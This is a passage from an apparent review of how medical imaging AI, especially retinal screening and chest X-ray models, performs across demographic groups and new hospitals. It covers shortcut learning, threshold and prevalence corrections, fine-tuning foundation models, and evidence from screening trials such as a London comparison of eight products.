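Macro-F1 rose in all 20 combinations of network and disease, but the average AUCs stayed close to 50, which is equivalent to guessing. The macro-F1 scores are no better. A model that called every patient normal would score about 24 among the Black patients in the macular data, 92.9% of whom were normal, and about 48 among the Asian patients in the retinopathy data. The best network, MambaVision-T, reached an AUC of 62.3 for macular degeneration and 68.7 for retinopathy, which is still poor for a screening test.

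The experiment also provides little evidence about equality. Its gap measure is the difference between the Asian and Black macro-F1 scores, which leaves out the White patients on whom the model was trained. A model that scored 60 for White patients and 25 for each of the other groups would have a gap of zero. The main results include neither this gap nor any score for White patients. Without scores for White patients, we can't tell whether the networks failed because the population changed or because they had learned little about the diseases.

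It's also unclear how much the edge mask contributed, because the developers did not report a version without the mask and gate. They did remove the branch for suspect features, the wider margins and the angular classifier one at a time, and each removal lowered macro-F1 by about one point on average. Some of the gain may have come from predicting rare diagnoses more often, which has nothing to do with race. With one network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, macro-F1 for retinopathy rose by 5.7 points while AUC fell by 0.5, so the model's cutoffs between diagnoses had shifted but it had not become better at ranking patients.

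### Correcting for how the X-ray was taken

Some shortcuts come from how staff take the image. In a posteroanterior (PA) chest X-ray, the beam enters through the back of a patient who is usually standing. In an anteroposterior (AP) X-ray, it enters through the front, as is usual for patients too ill to leave their beds. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examined 112,104 X-rays from the NIH collection and found higher odds of several abnormalities on AP images. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, were more than three times as high. A model can therefore learn to give AP images higher scores.

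This can produce underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as calling a sick patient healthy. Suppose a model detects 90% of the disease on AP images and 70% on PA images, regardless of group. If 75% of the sick patients in group A have AP images, but only 50% of those in group B do, the model detects 85% of the disease in group A and 80% in group B. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that sensitivity is 85% in both, removes the gap without using patients' race.

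*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports that Lotter (2024) reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups by choosing thresholds separately for each view. Sutariya and Petersen add that view position contributes a lot to a model's ability to recognize race. A clinic could apply this correction to a finished model with little effort. However, the developer has to choose the thresholds using diagnoses from the source population, and those thresholds may not suit a clinic with a different scanner or different patients.

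The view can't explain every racial difference. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found significant racial differences in false-positive rates in 114 of 117 chest X-ray models when it compared patients within the same hospital. The number fell to 102 when it also matched patients on view, and to 88 when it added age. Part of that fall may be due to smaller groups, in which real differences are harder to detect. However, Lotter's result concerns missed disease rather than false positives, and racial differences in sensitivity were rarely significant in these 117 models.

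The researchers pretrained some networks on equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories and others on reports with the racial terms removed. In both cases, false-positive rates at the shared threshold still differed between racial groups.

### Protecting the worst-served hospital or group

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, used GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses, on chest CT scans. In small datasets the weight can pile up on a single difficult group, so they added a penalty for uneven weights:

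loss = Σ w_g L_g + α × D(w, u)

Here w_g and L_g are the weight and loss of group g, and D measures how far the weights w are from equal weights u. A larger α is supposed to keep the weights closer together.

In the first experiment, the groups were four hospitals, and the model had to recognize COVID-19 in about 1,530 scans. Macro-F1 averaged over the hospitals was 0.835 with α = 0.5, compared with 0.827 for focal loss, a simpler method that gives hard cases more weight. All four hospitals supplied training scans, so the experiment did not test the model at a new hospital.

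One hospital scored below 0.5 with every method the researchers trained, probably because it had no COVID-19 scans in the validation set. Its F1 score for COVID-19 was therefore bound to be 0, and the average of the two classes could not exceed 0.5. The researchers instead attribute the low scores to a difference in the hospital's scanner or imaging protocol. At the other three hospitals, the advantage over focal loss averages 1.2 points, or about one scan per hospital.

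The second experiment covered 889 scans, four diagnoses and both sexes. The researchers used the eight combinations of sex and diagnosis as groups, because only five training scans showed squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer, in women. With α = 0.5, the F1 score for women with this cancer rose from 0.46 under focal loss to 0.64. Macro-F1 rose from 0.795 to 0.809 for men and from 0.758 to 0.822 for women, which narrowed the gap to 0.013. Johnny and colleagues describe this gap as the smallest, but by their own figures GroupDRO without the penalty had a gap of 0.0004.

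The penalty may have no effect. In the paper's equations, it appears neither in the rule that updates the weights nor in the gradient that trains the model, which is computed with the weights held fixed. If the software follows those equations, changing α does nothing, and the differences between settings are ordinary variation between training runs. The results are consistent with this, since they show no steady trend as α increases. The F1 score for women with squamous cell carcinoma was 0.53 at α = 0, 0.33 at 0.1, 0.38 at 0.3, 0.64 at 0.5 and 0.32 at 1.

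### Using the differences between hospitals

The most favourable result at unseen hospitals comes from Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*. They combined chest X-rays from NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and left out each collection in turn for testing. Their method starts from the observation that hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so a model can mistake a hospital's scanner for a sign of disease. To discourage this, they sort patients by age and sex and require the model's average error within each category to be the same at every hospital:

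E[Y − p given hospital, age, sex] = E[Y − p given age, sex]

Suppose a model's predicted probability of disease in older women is, on average, higher than the rate of recorded diagnoses at one hospital and lower at another. A second network would search for that pattern, and training would penalize the model for it.

| Training | AUC, unseen hospital | Equalized odds gap, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
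| Ordinary | 80.1 | 12.5 points |
| Without sorting by age and sex | 81.4 | 10.1 points |
| With randomized hospital labels | 82.5 | 9.0 points |
| Full method | 84.2 | 6.8 points |

The gap nearly halved while AUC rose. Three other source-only methods also had smaller gaps than ordinary training, at 7.9 to 8.4 points. But the article doesn't state which groups the gap compares or give sensitivity for each group. It also doesn't establish that the network at the core of the model was pretrained without X-rays from the held-out hospital.

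The explanation is also open to doubt. Bai and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from real information about hospitals, but the version with randomized labels achieved about 60% of it. Their method also assumes that, among patients of the same age and sex, the choice of hospital is unrelated to unmeasured factors that affect the diagnosis. They give the referral of complex cases to specialist centres as an example of how patients end up at different hospitals, but such referrals would break this assumption because age and sex don't capture how complex a case is.

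To try the same thing on retinal disease, a developer would need images from several hospitals, with every patient's age and sex, but few retinal datasets record both.

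## How much do a few labelled images from the new population help?

Labelled images from the new clinic let a developer find and fix faults that unlabelled images can't reveal. A few dozen may be enough to correct a badly placed threshold, and in some retinal experiments a few hundred were enough to adapt a pretrained model to a new population. Checking whether the gap between groups has closed usually takes more, often hundreds of patients with the disease in each group.

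The main remedies, from lightest to heaviest, are:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The score at which the clinic refers a patient | Diagnoses for a sample of patients |
| Prevalence correction | Every score, by one factor | The local prevalence |
| Recalibration | Every score, by a fitted curve | Diagnoses for a sample of patients |
| New last layer | How the model combines its features | Typically a hundred or more labelled images |
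| Full fine-tuning | The whole network | Typically several hundred labelled images or more |

The first three normally don't change how the model ranks patients within a group, so they can't raise that group's AUC. If a worse camera makes one group's sick patients look like its healthy ones, the developer has to change the features or the way the model combines them.

### Moving the threshold

Specialists grade a sample of local images, and the clinic sets the new threshold at the score that, for example, 90% of the sick patients reach. This could have fixed the RETFound glaucoma model that flagged nearly everyone at its old threshold. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD) for Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a review of a model that estimates heart risk from retinal photographs, recommends confirming or recalibrating thresholds in each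 target population.

Choosing one new threshold for everyone can also change the gap in sensitivity between groups. Suppose healthy people score 0 on average, sick people in group A score 2 and sick people in group B score 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 1.5, sensitivity is 69% in group A and 50% in group B. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises sensitivity to 93% and 84%, which narrows the gap from 19 points to 9. But it also raises the share of healthy people the model refers from 7% to 31%, and the clinic may not have enough specialists to see them.

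### Correcting for prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, a clinic can correct the scores without retraining anything. For a calibrated score s, a source prevalence π and an image with likelihood ratio L, Bayes' rule gives

s / (1 − s) = L × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio stays the same if sick people look the same in both places and healthy people do too. The clinic can therefore replace the source prevalence π with its own, π′, and get a new score s′:

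s′ / (1 − s′) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If 20% of patients in the source population are sick, the prevalence odds are 1/4. A score of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. At a clinic where 10% are sick, the prevalence odds are 1/9. The patient's new odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which gives a score of 4/13, or about 0.31.

Any error in the estimated prevalence carries over to the corrected score. If specialists find 20 sick people among 200, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 6% to 14%, so the corrected score could be between 0.20 and 0.39.

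Asiaee and Aryan apply the correction separately to each demographic group. This can make the scores accurate in every group but still widen the gap in sensitivity between groups. Suppose prevalence falls from 20% to 10% in one group only, and the clinic refers everyone with a risk of at least 40%. In that group, an original score of 0.60 becomes 0.40 after correction, so the clinic no longer refers sick people whose original scores were between 0.40 and 0.60.

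The correction also fails if sick or healthy patients look different at the new clinic, or if its specialists use a different labelling rule. A clinic with some diagnoses can check for this by comparing its patients' scores with those at the source, separately for sick and healthy patients in each demographic group. With few patients, the comparison may miss a real difference.

Asiaee and Aryan also propose a procedure that estimates each group's prevalence, corrects the scores and then picks a threshold for each group to equalize referral rates. In a test on artificial data, two groups started with prevalences of 30% and 50% and then swapped them. The procedure cut the gap in referral rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points. But the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, which is a bad trade in diagnosis. Most of the benefit came from the separate thresholds,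 since choosing them without correcting the scores left a referral-rate gap of only 0.023. None of the tests used medical images.

### Calibrating every group to one prevalence

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) uses the same formula to weaken shortcuts. It calibrates every group to one common prevalence, so that belonging to a group no longer raises or lowers a patient's score. In the earlier example of macular degeneration, the same signs gave an older patient a score of 50% and a younger one 31%. Calibrated to a common prevalence of 15%, both would score 41% and be referred at a threshold of 40%. The drawback is that 41% isn't the true risk for either patient.

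Kina and Petersen studied the detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. They built training sets in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.995 on test patients for whom the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis. On patients for whom it did not, the AUC was 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

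Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without a drain gave an AUC of 0.73 in both sets. Recalibration could change these AUCs because each one compares sick patients from one group with healthy patients from the other, but it left the order of patients within each group essentially the same. The network must therefore have learned some signs of the disease along with the drain. Recalibration also did better than a more extensive change, retraining the last layer on a small balanced set, with a harmonic mean of the two AUCs of 0.73 compared with 0.56.

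Recalibration overcorrected MedImageInsight, a pretrained network that Kina and Petersen left unchanged apart from a new classifier. AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on images where the shortcut had helped and rose from 0.64 to 0.89 where it had hurt, so the model now did worse on the first set than on the second. The test sets had only 100 images each, and the groups were not demographic. To use the method for race or sex, a clinic would have to know every patient's group.

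### Fitting a pretrained retinal model

A foundation model is a large network trained on a huge collection of images, usually without diagnoses, before being fitted to a particular task. RETFound learned by reconstructing hidden parts of about 900,000 retinal photographs. To fit such a model to a new population, a developer can train only a new last layer or fine-tune every layer. Training only the last layer may work better when there is little data. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* found that RETFound did substantially better with a new last layer than with fine-tuning.

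A retinal foundation model isn't always necessary. In *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective*, Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025) fitted one such model, RETFound, and three networks pretrained on everyday pictures to as few as 100 retinal images, half of them showing disease. With 400 or fewer images, RETFound detected glaucoma better than ResNet50, an older network, in nearly every test. But SwinV2, a newer general-purpose network, did about as well as RETFound.

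Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of how local labels affect equality, *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* They fine-tuned RETFound, whose pretraining data included no images from South America, to detect retinopathy in BRSET, the São Paulo dataset. The full training set had about 850 photographs, half with retinopathy, and they repeated the experiment with smaller random samples. The gaps are differences in AUC points between the best-served and worst-served groups.

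| Share of training data | AUC | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.7 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 86.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 81.3 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 68.9 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 53.6 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

With all the data, accuracy was highest, the age gap was smallest, and the worst-served age group had an AUC of about 85. Clinics want this kind of improvement because it doesn't come from levelling down. The small age gap in the last row means little, since that model was barely better than guessing. The sex gap, however, was largest with all the data. The age gap rose and fell as the sample shrank, which suggests that chance played a large part. Some age groups had so few patients that a random sample could leave out nearly all of them.

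Queiroz and colleagues also found smaller gaps with RETFound than with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the full training set. That network had an age gap of 22.3 points and an AUC of only 65.3, so it was a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show that retinal pretraining is fairer than pretraining on everyday pictures.

### Choosing whose images to label

A clinic that can label only a few images has to decide which patients' images to label. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, tested this choice on the handheld photographs from Itabuna. They fine-tuned RETFound-Green, a retinal model pretrained with relatively little computing power, on patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or both. Each training set had 1,000 healthy images and 100 to 400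 with retinopathy.

With 100 diseased retinal images, training on younger patients gave better overall results than training on older ones, but with 400, training on older patients was better. Average precision for the mixed set rose from 0.736 with 100 diseased images to 0.827 with 400, and it did not differ significantly from that of either age group alone at either size. With 300, the mixed set was significantly better than the older patients alone. Labelling both age groups therefore looks like the safest choice for retinal images, though not for every task. On chest X-rays, with 100 diseased images, training on either age group alone gave better results than training on the mixed set.

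There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The margins of error cover the choice of test patients but not the variation between training runs, and the published counts are inconsistent. The paper reports a prevalence of 8.7% among older patients. Even 8.7% of all 4,147 photographs would be only 361 diseased images, fewer than the 400 that the largest training set of older patients required.

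### Does the pretraining population matter?

Training on local labels may not undo every effect of the images used to pretrain a model. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models using two large fundus cohorts* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model pretrained on 904,170 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London with one pretrained on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. The London patients were ethnically mixed, with an average age of 69, while the Shanghai participants were all Chinese, with an average age of 47. The researchers then fitted both models to the same labelled London images, either by training a new last layer or by fine-tuning the whole model.

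The age of the pretraining patients affected how well the models detected retinopathy in different age groups. With new last layers for this task, the Shanghai model's AUC was 0.073 higher than the London model's in people under 40 and 0.047 lower in people over 70. Only 1.5% of the London pretraining data came from people under 40, compared with 27.9% of the Shanghai data. When the researchers replaced about a third of the London images with synthetic ones that resembled the young Shanghai participants, retinopathy detection improved in young patients.

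Ethnicity showed no such pattern. The Shanghai model sometimes did better than the London one in White and Black patients, and in one test of macular oedema its AUC in White patients was 0.111 higher. Sex showed no consistent pattern either. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more balance in age during pretraining can make a retinal model fairer, but more balance in ethnicity and sex may not.

The evidence for an effect of age is stronger than the evidence against an effect of ethnicity. The inconsistent pattern across ethnic groups could also arise if those groups were too small in the test to measure well. The significance tests compare five training runs per model on the same test patients, so they are weak evidence that another set of patients would give the same result. The comparison also measures which model did better in each group, not how large the gaps between groups were under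 either model.

*FairEnc* builds fairness into the pretraining. Its developers then fitted new last layers to colour photographs from 656 patients in Egypt, using about 930 images for each layer. On the original American dataset, FairEnc with new last layers had an AUC of 75.6, compared with 73.7 for CLIP, the general image-and-text model on which it builds.

On the Egyptian photographs, the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy returned. FairEnc's equalized odds gap was 6.5 points for age and 2.5 for sex, compared with 9.7 and 3.3 for CLIP, but its overall AUC was 71.7, compared with CLIP's 75.1. Its AUC was lower than CLIP's for both sexes and all three age groups, including the worst-served age group (66.6 compared with 71.0), so by this measure the smaller gaps came with levelling down. FairEnc's results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the drop in AUC is uncertain.

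### Learning a shortcut from the local labels

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely more on a patient's age. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 main blocks on PAPILA, a Spanish glaucoma dataset with 420 usable eyes. The healthy patients in PAPILA are younger than those with glaucoma. AUC hardly changed, from 0.826 before fine-tuning to between 0.827 and 0.837 in three runs. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

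So an older person without glaucoma became more likely to get a high score than a younger one. Comparing patients of similar age exposed this problem, which the overall AUC did not show. Before fine-tuning, AUC was 0.04 lower among age-matched patients than among all patients, and afterwards it was about 0.10 lower.

On a larger Chinese dataset of 6,713 eyes, where age was only weakly related to glaucoma, fine-tuning raised AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the loss in AUC under age matching stayed at 0.01. The two datasets differ in both size and age pattern, so Sharma's results can't show which made the difference. A clinic can still take the simple precaution of labelling healthy and sick patients of similar ages. Neither dataset records ethnicity, so they can't be used to test whether the same thing happens with race.

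### How many labels it takes to see a gap

Only sick patients count towards sensitivity, so a large set of labels can contain little information about it. If a model finds a share p of n sick patients, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a model's sensitivity is 85%, an estimate from 30 sick patients has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and an estimate from 300 has a margin of about 4. The margin for the gap between two groups of equal size is √2 times as large, because both groups' estimates are uncertain.

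| Sick patients in each group | Margin for a sensitivity of 85% | Margin for the gap | Patients to grade in each group if 10% are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 points | 18 points | 300 |
| 100 | 7 points | 10 points | 1,000 |
| 300 | 4 points | 6 points | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 3 points | 10,000 |

A clinic needs about 200 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 90% and 80%, and about 680 for a gap between 90% and 85%. Grading only the patients the model refers would save work, but it would leave out the missed cases the clinic is trying to count. Two eyes from one patient provide less information than eyes from two patients, so using the number of images as the sample size makes the margin of error look too small.

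Even very large collections contain few images of severe disease. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) divides 90,595 EyePACS photographs by patients' ethnicity. The largest group, Latin American patients, has 53,960 images, but only 231 show grade 4 retinopathy. A test set of 15% of the images would include about 35 of these, giving a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### A separate threshold for each group

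When a gap is large and well measured, the most direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. This can equalize sensitivity exactly in the patients used to set the thresholds, without retraining the model. But, as in the two-group example at the start, lowering a group's threshold also means more of its healthy people are referred, so specificity may become unequal instead.

Separate thresholds can create a gap if the clinic sets them with too few labels. Suppose a model works equally well for two groups, and the clinic sets each group's threshold to catch 85% of the 30 sick patients it has labelled in that group. By chance alone, the groups' true sensitivities would differ by about 7 percentage points on average. With so few labels, a shared threshold may be fairer.

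Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge that using patients' group labels raises privacy concerns. European data-protection law places extra limits on using data about racial or ethnic origin, and some patients may not want to share it. Measuring a gap requires recording groups for at least some patients, which partly answers these concerns. But a clinic could measure the gap with a sample of volunteers, whereas separate thresholds require the information from everyone.

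A more basic objection is that two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their race or sex. If the scores are calibrated, the clinic might refer a woman with a 25% risk and turn away a man with a 30% risk. Discrimination law also tends to treat an openly race-based rule more strictly than a neutral rule with unequal effects. Defenders of separate thresholds reply that a single threshold already treats people unequally if it misses more of the disease in one group. They can add that leaving race out of the rule doesn't stop the model from using it, since networks can recognize race from retinal images.

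For years, standard formulas for kidney function adjusted for race, giving Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their treatment. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a formula without race. A lower referral threshold for a badly served group would instead send more of its members to a specialist, but this is justified only as long as the group is worse served. The age correction that Schrouff and colleagues fitted in general intensive care made the gap larger in cardiac units.

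Race is also a crude proxy for differences between images. If a worse camera causes the gap, a clinic can set a separate threshold for that camera, as Lotter did for X-ray views, instead of using patients' race.

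## What do trials and screening programmes show about retinal AI in different populations?

Commercial retinal systems can work well without adaptation in populations unlike their training data, but some products perform much more equally across groups than others. Across eight products compared in London, the gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 7. In the main trial of an adapted system, the maker had changed the software to suit a cheaper camera, not a different group of patients. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial gap.

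### Adapting a system to a cheaper camera

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor's involvement. It needs a desktop camera and two pictures of each eye. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, explain that its cost, size and workload often prevent clinics serving poor, rural and minority patients from using it. To widen access, the maker, Digital Diagnostics, modified the software for a handheld camera, a form of domain adaptation to a new device. This camera takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and a smaller field of view.

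The researchers preregistered a trial of the modified system, and the software was locked before the trial began. They enrolled 626 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at eight American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after two hours of training. Certified photographers then took wide stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans of the same eyes, and three experts graded these images to determine who had retinopathy.

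The system found 79.6% of the diseased eyes and cleared 88.4% of the others. Counted by patient, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%. These results met the trial's targets of showing sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. Experts who graded the same handheld pictures found only 67.2% of the diseased eyes but almost never raised a false alarm.

The system also missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to lesions outside the camera's view. But 12 of the 14 eyes had macular oedema, which affects the centre of the retina and can be hard to see in a single flat photograph.

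The article reports no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex, but it gives only p-values, not the sensitivity or specificity for each group. For sex, the p-values were 0.066 for sensitivity and 0.057 for specificity, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If half of the 311 diseased eyes belonged to women, a p-value of 0.066 would correspond to a gap in sensitivity of roughly 8 percentage points. If the disease was equally common in all groups, about 54 of the diseased eyes belonged to Black patients, and the margin of error for the gap in sensitivity between Black and other patients would be about 12 percentage points. The trial gives little assurance that the system works equally well for these groups.

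Digital Diagnostics funded the trial, and its authors include people affiliated with the company and with Baxter, which makes the camera. An outside research organization managed the trial and kept the company from accessing the data until the end.

### Lower sensitivity, wider access

The original system had a sensitivity of 87.2% per patient in an earlier trial with different participants, so the handheld version probably misses more disease in the people it examines. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that it could still find more disease overall:

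share of sick people found ≈ share examined × share with readable images × sensitivity

By their estimate, the handheld version finds more sick people than the original if it reaches at least 7% more people. For example, if the original reaches 10% of a population and the handheld version reaches 20%, the original finds about 9% of the sick people and the handheld version about 16%, ignoring unreadable images.

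Whether the handheld camera narrows a gap between groups depends on which clinics adopt it. A clinic with no eye screening gains a test that finds about four in five patients with the disease, but a clinic that replaces its desktop camera gives its patients a less sensitive test. The trial measured accuracy rather than adoption, and Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge that it was not designed to show whether the system improves health equity.

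### An unadapted system in Perth

Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, tested a Google system on 1,682 photographs of 864 Aboriginal patients with diabetes in Perth, Australia. Its developers had trained it on 2.3 million retinal photographs. The researchers did not adapt it to the Perth patients, and its thresholds were fixed before the study.

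The system detected more-than-mild retinopathy with 98.0% sensitivity and 95.1% specificity, compared with 87.1% and 97.0% for a retina specialist grading the same images. For sight-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity was 96.2% and the specialist's was 84.4%. A panel of three other specialists provided the reference diagnoses.

These are strong results for an unadapted model in a population whose retinas are, on average, much more pigmented than those of UK Biobank's mostly white participants. In earlier studies in India and Thailand, the same system had sensitivities of 88.9% to 96.8% for moderate or worse retinopathy. Training on a very large collection of images may therefore make adaptation less necessary for this disease.

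However, the study compared the system with a doctor and did not compare Indigenous patients with other patients, so it can't reveal a gap between groups. The analysis of more-than-mild disease also left out 321 photographs (19% of the total) because the system, the specialist or the panel could not grade them.

### Eight products in one London programme

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence about gaps between groups. The researchers invited 25 companies to submit systems for testing on images from the diabetic eye screening programme in north-east London, and eight took part. The images came from about 200,000 screening visits by 126,365 people. White patients accounted for 32% of the visits, Black patients for 17% and South Asian patients for 39%. No company had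 trained its system on images from this programme or adapted it to them.

The programme would use such a system to clear patients with a negative result, and human graders would look at the rest. The table shows the share of visits that each system flagged, first among patients with referable disease and then among patients without it. It excludes visits whose images the human graders judged ungradable.

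| System | Sensitivity, White / Black / South Asian | Flagged without referable disease, White / Black / South Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Retmarker | 87.6% / 80.3% / 82.8% | 32.5% / 23.6% / 19.4% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% / 83.9% / 86.4% | 54.4% / 37.8% / 38.5% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% / 87.4% / 89.3% | 25.2% / 26.7% / 25.5% |
| Remidio | 87.8% / 85.3% / 87.1% | 17.2% / 21.8% / 19.7% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% / 94.2% / 96.1% | 62.4% / 56.7% / 60.3% |
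| NEC | 99.1% / 98.2% / 98.6% | 70.5% / 69.3% / 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% / 98.5% / 98.3% | 35.8% / 48.1% / 39.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% / 84.0% / 84.6% | 10.0% / 16.3% / 15.1% |

England requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85%. Retmarker and DRISTi met that standard for White patients but not for Black patients.

The gaps seem to have different causes. DRISTi flagged White patients more often than Black patients whether or not they had referable disease, so its scores were probably higher for White patients in general. The White patients were older and false alarms rose with age, but by a rough calculation age accounts for only about 3 of the 17 percentage points between the two groups' false-alarm rates. Setting a separate threshold for each group could narrow DRISTi's gap in sensitivity, but would not be enough for OphtAI or Remidio, which detected a smaller share of the disease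 in Black patients and also raised more false alarms among them. Those systems would need better features, or a better way of combining them.

*Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, a study of another test set, also shows that a shared threshold can affect groups differently. The software's AUC was higher for Caucasian patients than for Asian or African patients. But at the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 84.0% for Caucasian patients and 92.0% for Latin American patients.

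Rudnicka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance was equitable across groups, which is a fair description of the results for more serious disease. All eight systems found at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and at least 96.7% of cases at the stage before it. Each system's sensitivity for these stages typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups, though by up to 7 points for the oldest patients.

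Most of the variation between ethnic groups came from patients with mild retinopathy and signs of disease in the macula, who made up 76% of referable cases. They were a larger share of referable cases among Black patients than among White patients, but that difference explains only about 1 point of DRISTi's 7-point gap. Missing these patients usually does less immediate harm. Among 18,887 referable cases in patients with good eyesight, each system missed 5 to 24 that doctors had referred urgently.

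This study used the programme's final grades as the correct answers. A second grader checks only 10% of the images that the first grader considers free of retinopathy, so some missed disease was probably counted as healthy. If human graders miss more disease in one group than another, the study can't detect that difference. The eight companies volunteered to take part, and other companies that declined may have expected worse results.

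### Images that nobody can grade

In London, human graders could not grade the images from 2.8% of visits, according to counts in the *Supplementary appendix* by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers (2025). The share was similar for White patients (3.2%) and Black patients (3.4%), and lower for South Asian patients (2.3%). It varied little with deprivation but greatly with age, from 0.6% of visits by people aged 30 to 44 to 6.8% of visits by people aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils, both common in old age, can obscure the retina.

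When a patient's images are ungradable, a safe system flags the patient so that a person can examine them. EyeArt flagged about 96% of the visits that human graders found ungradable, while MONA flagged only about 36% (calculated from the published figures). Without a further check, the programme would have cleared the ungradable visits that were not flagged.

Counting ungradable visits as cases that MONA should flag doubles the gap in its sensitivity between younger and older patients. Among gradable visits, sensitivity was 90.2% for patients under 30 and 76.2% for those aged 75 or over, a gap of 14 points. With ungradable visits included, the figures fall to 87.4% and 59.1%, a gap of 28 points.

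The handheld-camera trial had a similar problem. Among participants who completed the trial, the researchers could not fully analyse the results of 16% of those aged 65 or over, compared with 6% of younger ones. When the researchers assumed, as a worst case, that the system was wrong about every eye with an unreadable image, sensitivity per eye fell from 79.6% to 64.5%. In practice, the system refers patients with unreadable images to an eye doctor, so they get a diagnosis only if they can attend the appointment.

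### Who is screened and who is treated

A sensitive test helps only people who take it and then receive care. Suppose a programme screens 80% of the sick people in group A, detects disease in 90% of those it screens, and 80% of those it refers see a specialist. Then 58% of the sick people in group A see one. If the programme screens only 50% of the sick people in group B, detects disease in 80% of them, and 50% of those it refers see a specialist, the figure is 20%. Raising the model's sensitivity in group B to 90% would increase that to 22.5%, while raising screening attendance to 80% would increase it to 32%.

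Access to eye care can differ greatly between populations. Chia and colleagues report that almost half of Indigenous Australians are screened less often than national guidelines recommend, and that Indigenous patients are less likely to receive follow-up care after a referral. In the United States, Abràmoff and colleagues cite insurance data showing that only 15.3% of people with diabetes have regular eye examinations.

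AI can improve attendance at specialist appointments by giving patients their results before they leave the clinic. In a randomized trial in Tanzania, people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend one as those in the comparison group, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). They also saw a specialist sooner. Doubling attendance would double the number of patients treated, while raising a model's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase it by only a quarter.

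The Tanzanian trial compared two ways of running a screening service, not an adapted model with an unadapted one, so it doesn't measure the effect of adaptation. According to the Chinese news outlet TMTPost (2026), the researchers stress that better screening must come with better access to specialists.

Evidence from richer countries is weaker. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review for the UK National Screening Committee, focused on four before-and-after studies of AI screening in Spain and the United States. The studies measured outcomes such as screening rates and follow-up attendance, but none measured whether fewer people lost their sight. The reviewers found methodological flaws in all four.

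Cost can also keep AI from the patients with the least access. Nakayama and colleagues compared the American system's fee of $25 per patient with the $1.81 that Brazil's public health service paid for an ophthalmologist's consultation and the $4.38 it paid for a retinal examination. At those 2022 prices, even a perfectly fair system would have been hard to justify in a clinic that already had an ophthalmologist.

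### What regulators and screening authorities require

Regulators increasingly ask developers how their systems perform in different groups, but they have not set a maximum gap in performance between groups. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers report results for relevant subgroups, including by sex, age, race and ethnicity. In the handheld-camera trial, which the researchers designed with advice from the FDA, the success criteria covered only overall sensitivity and specificity.

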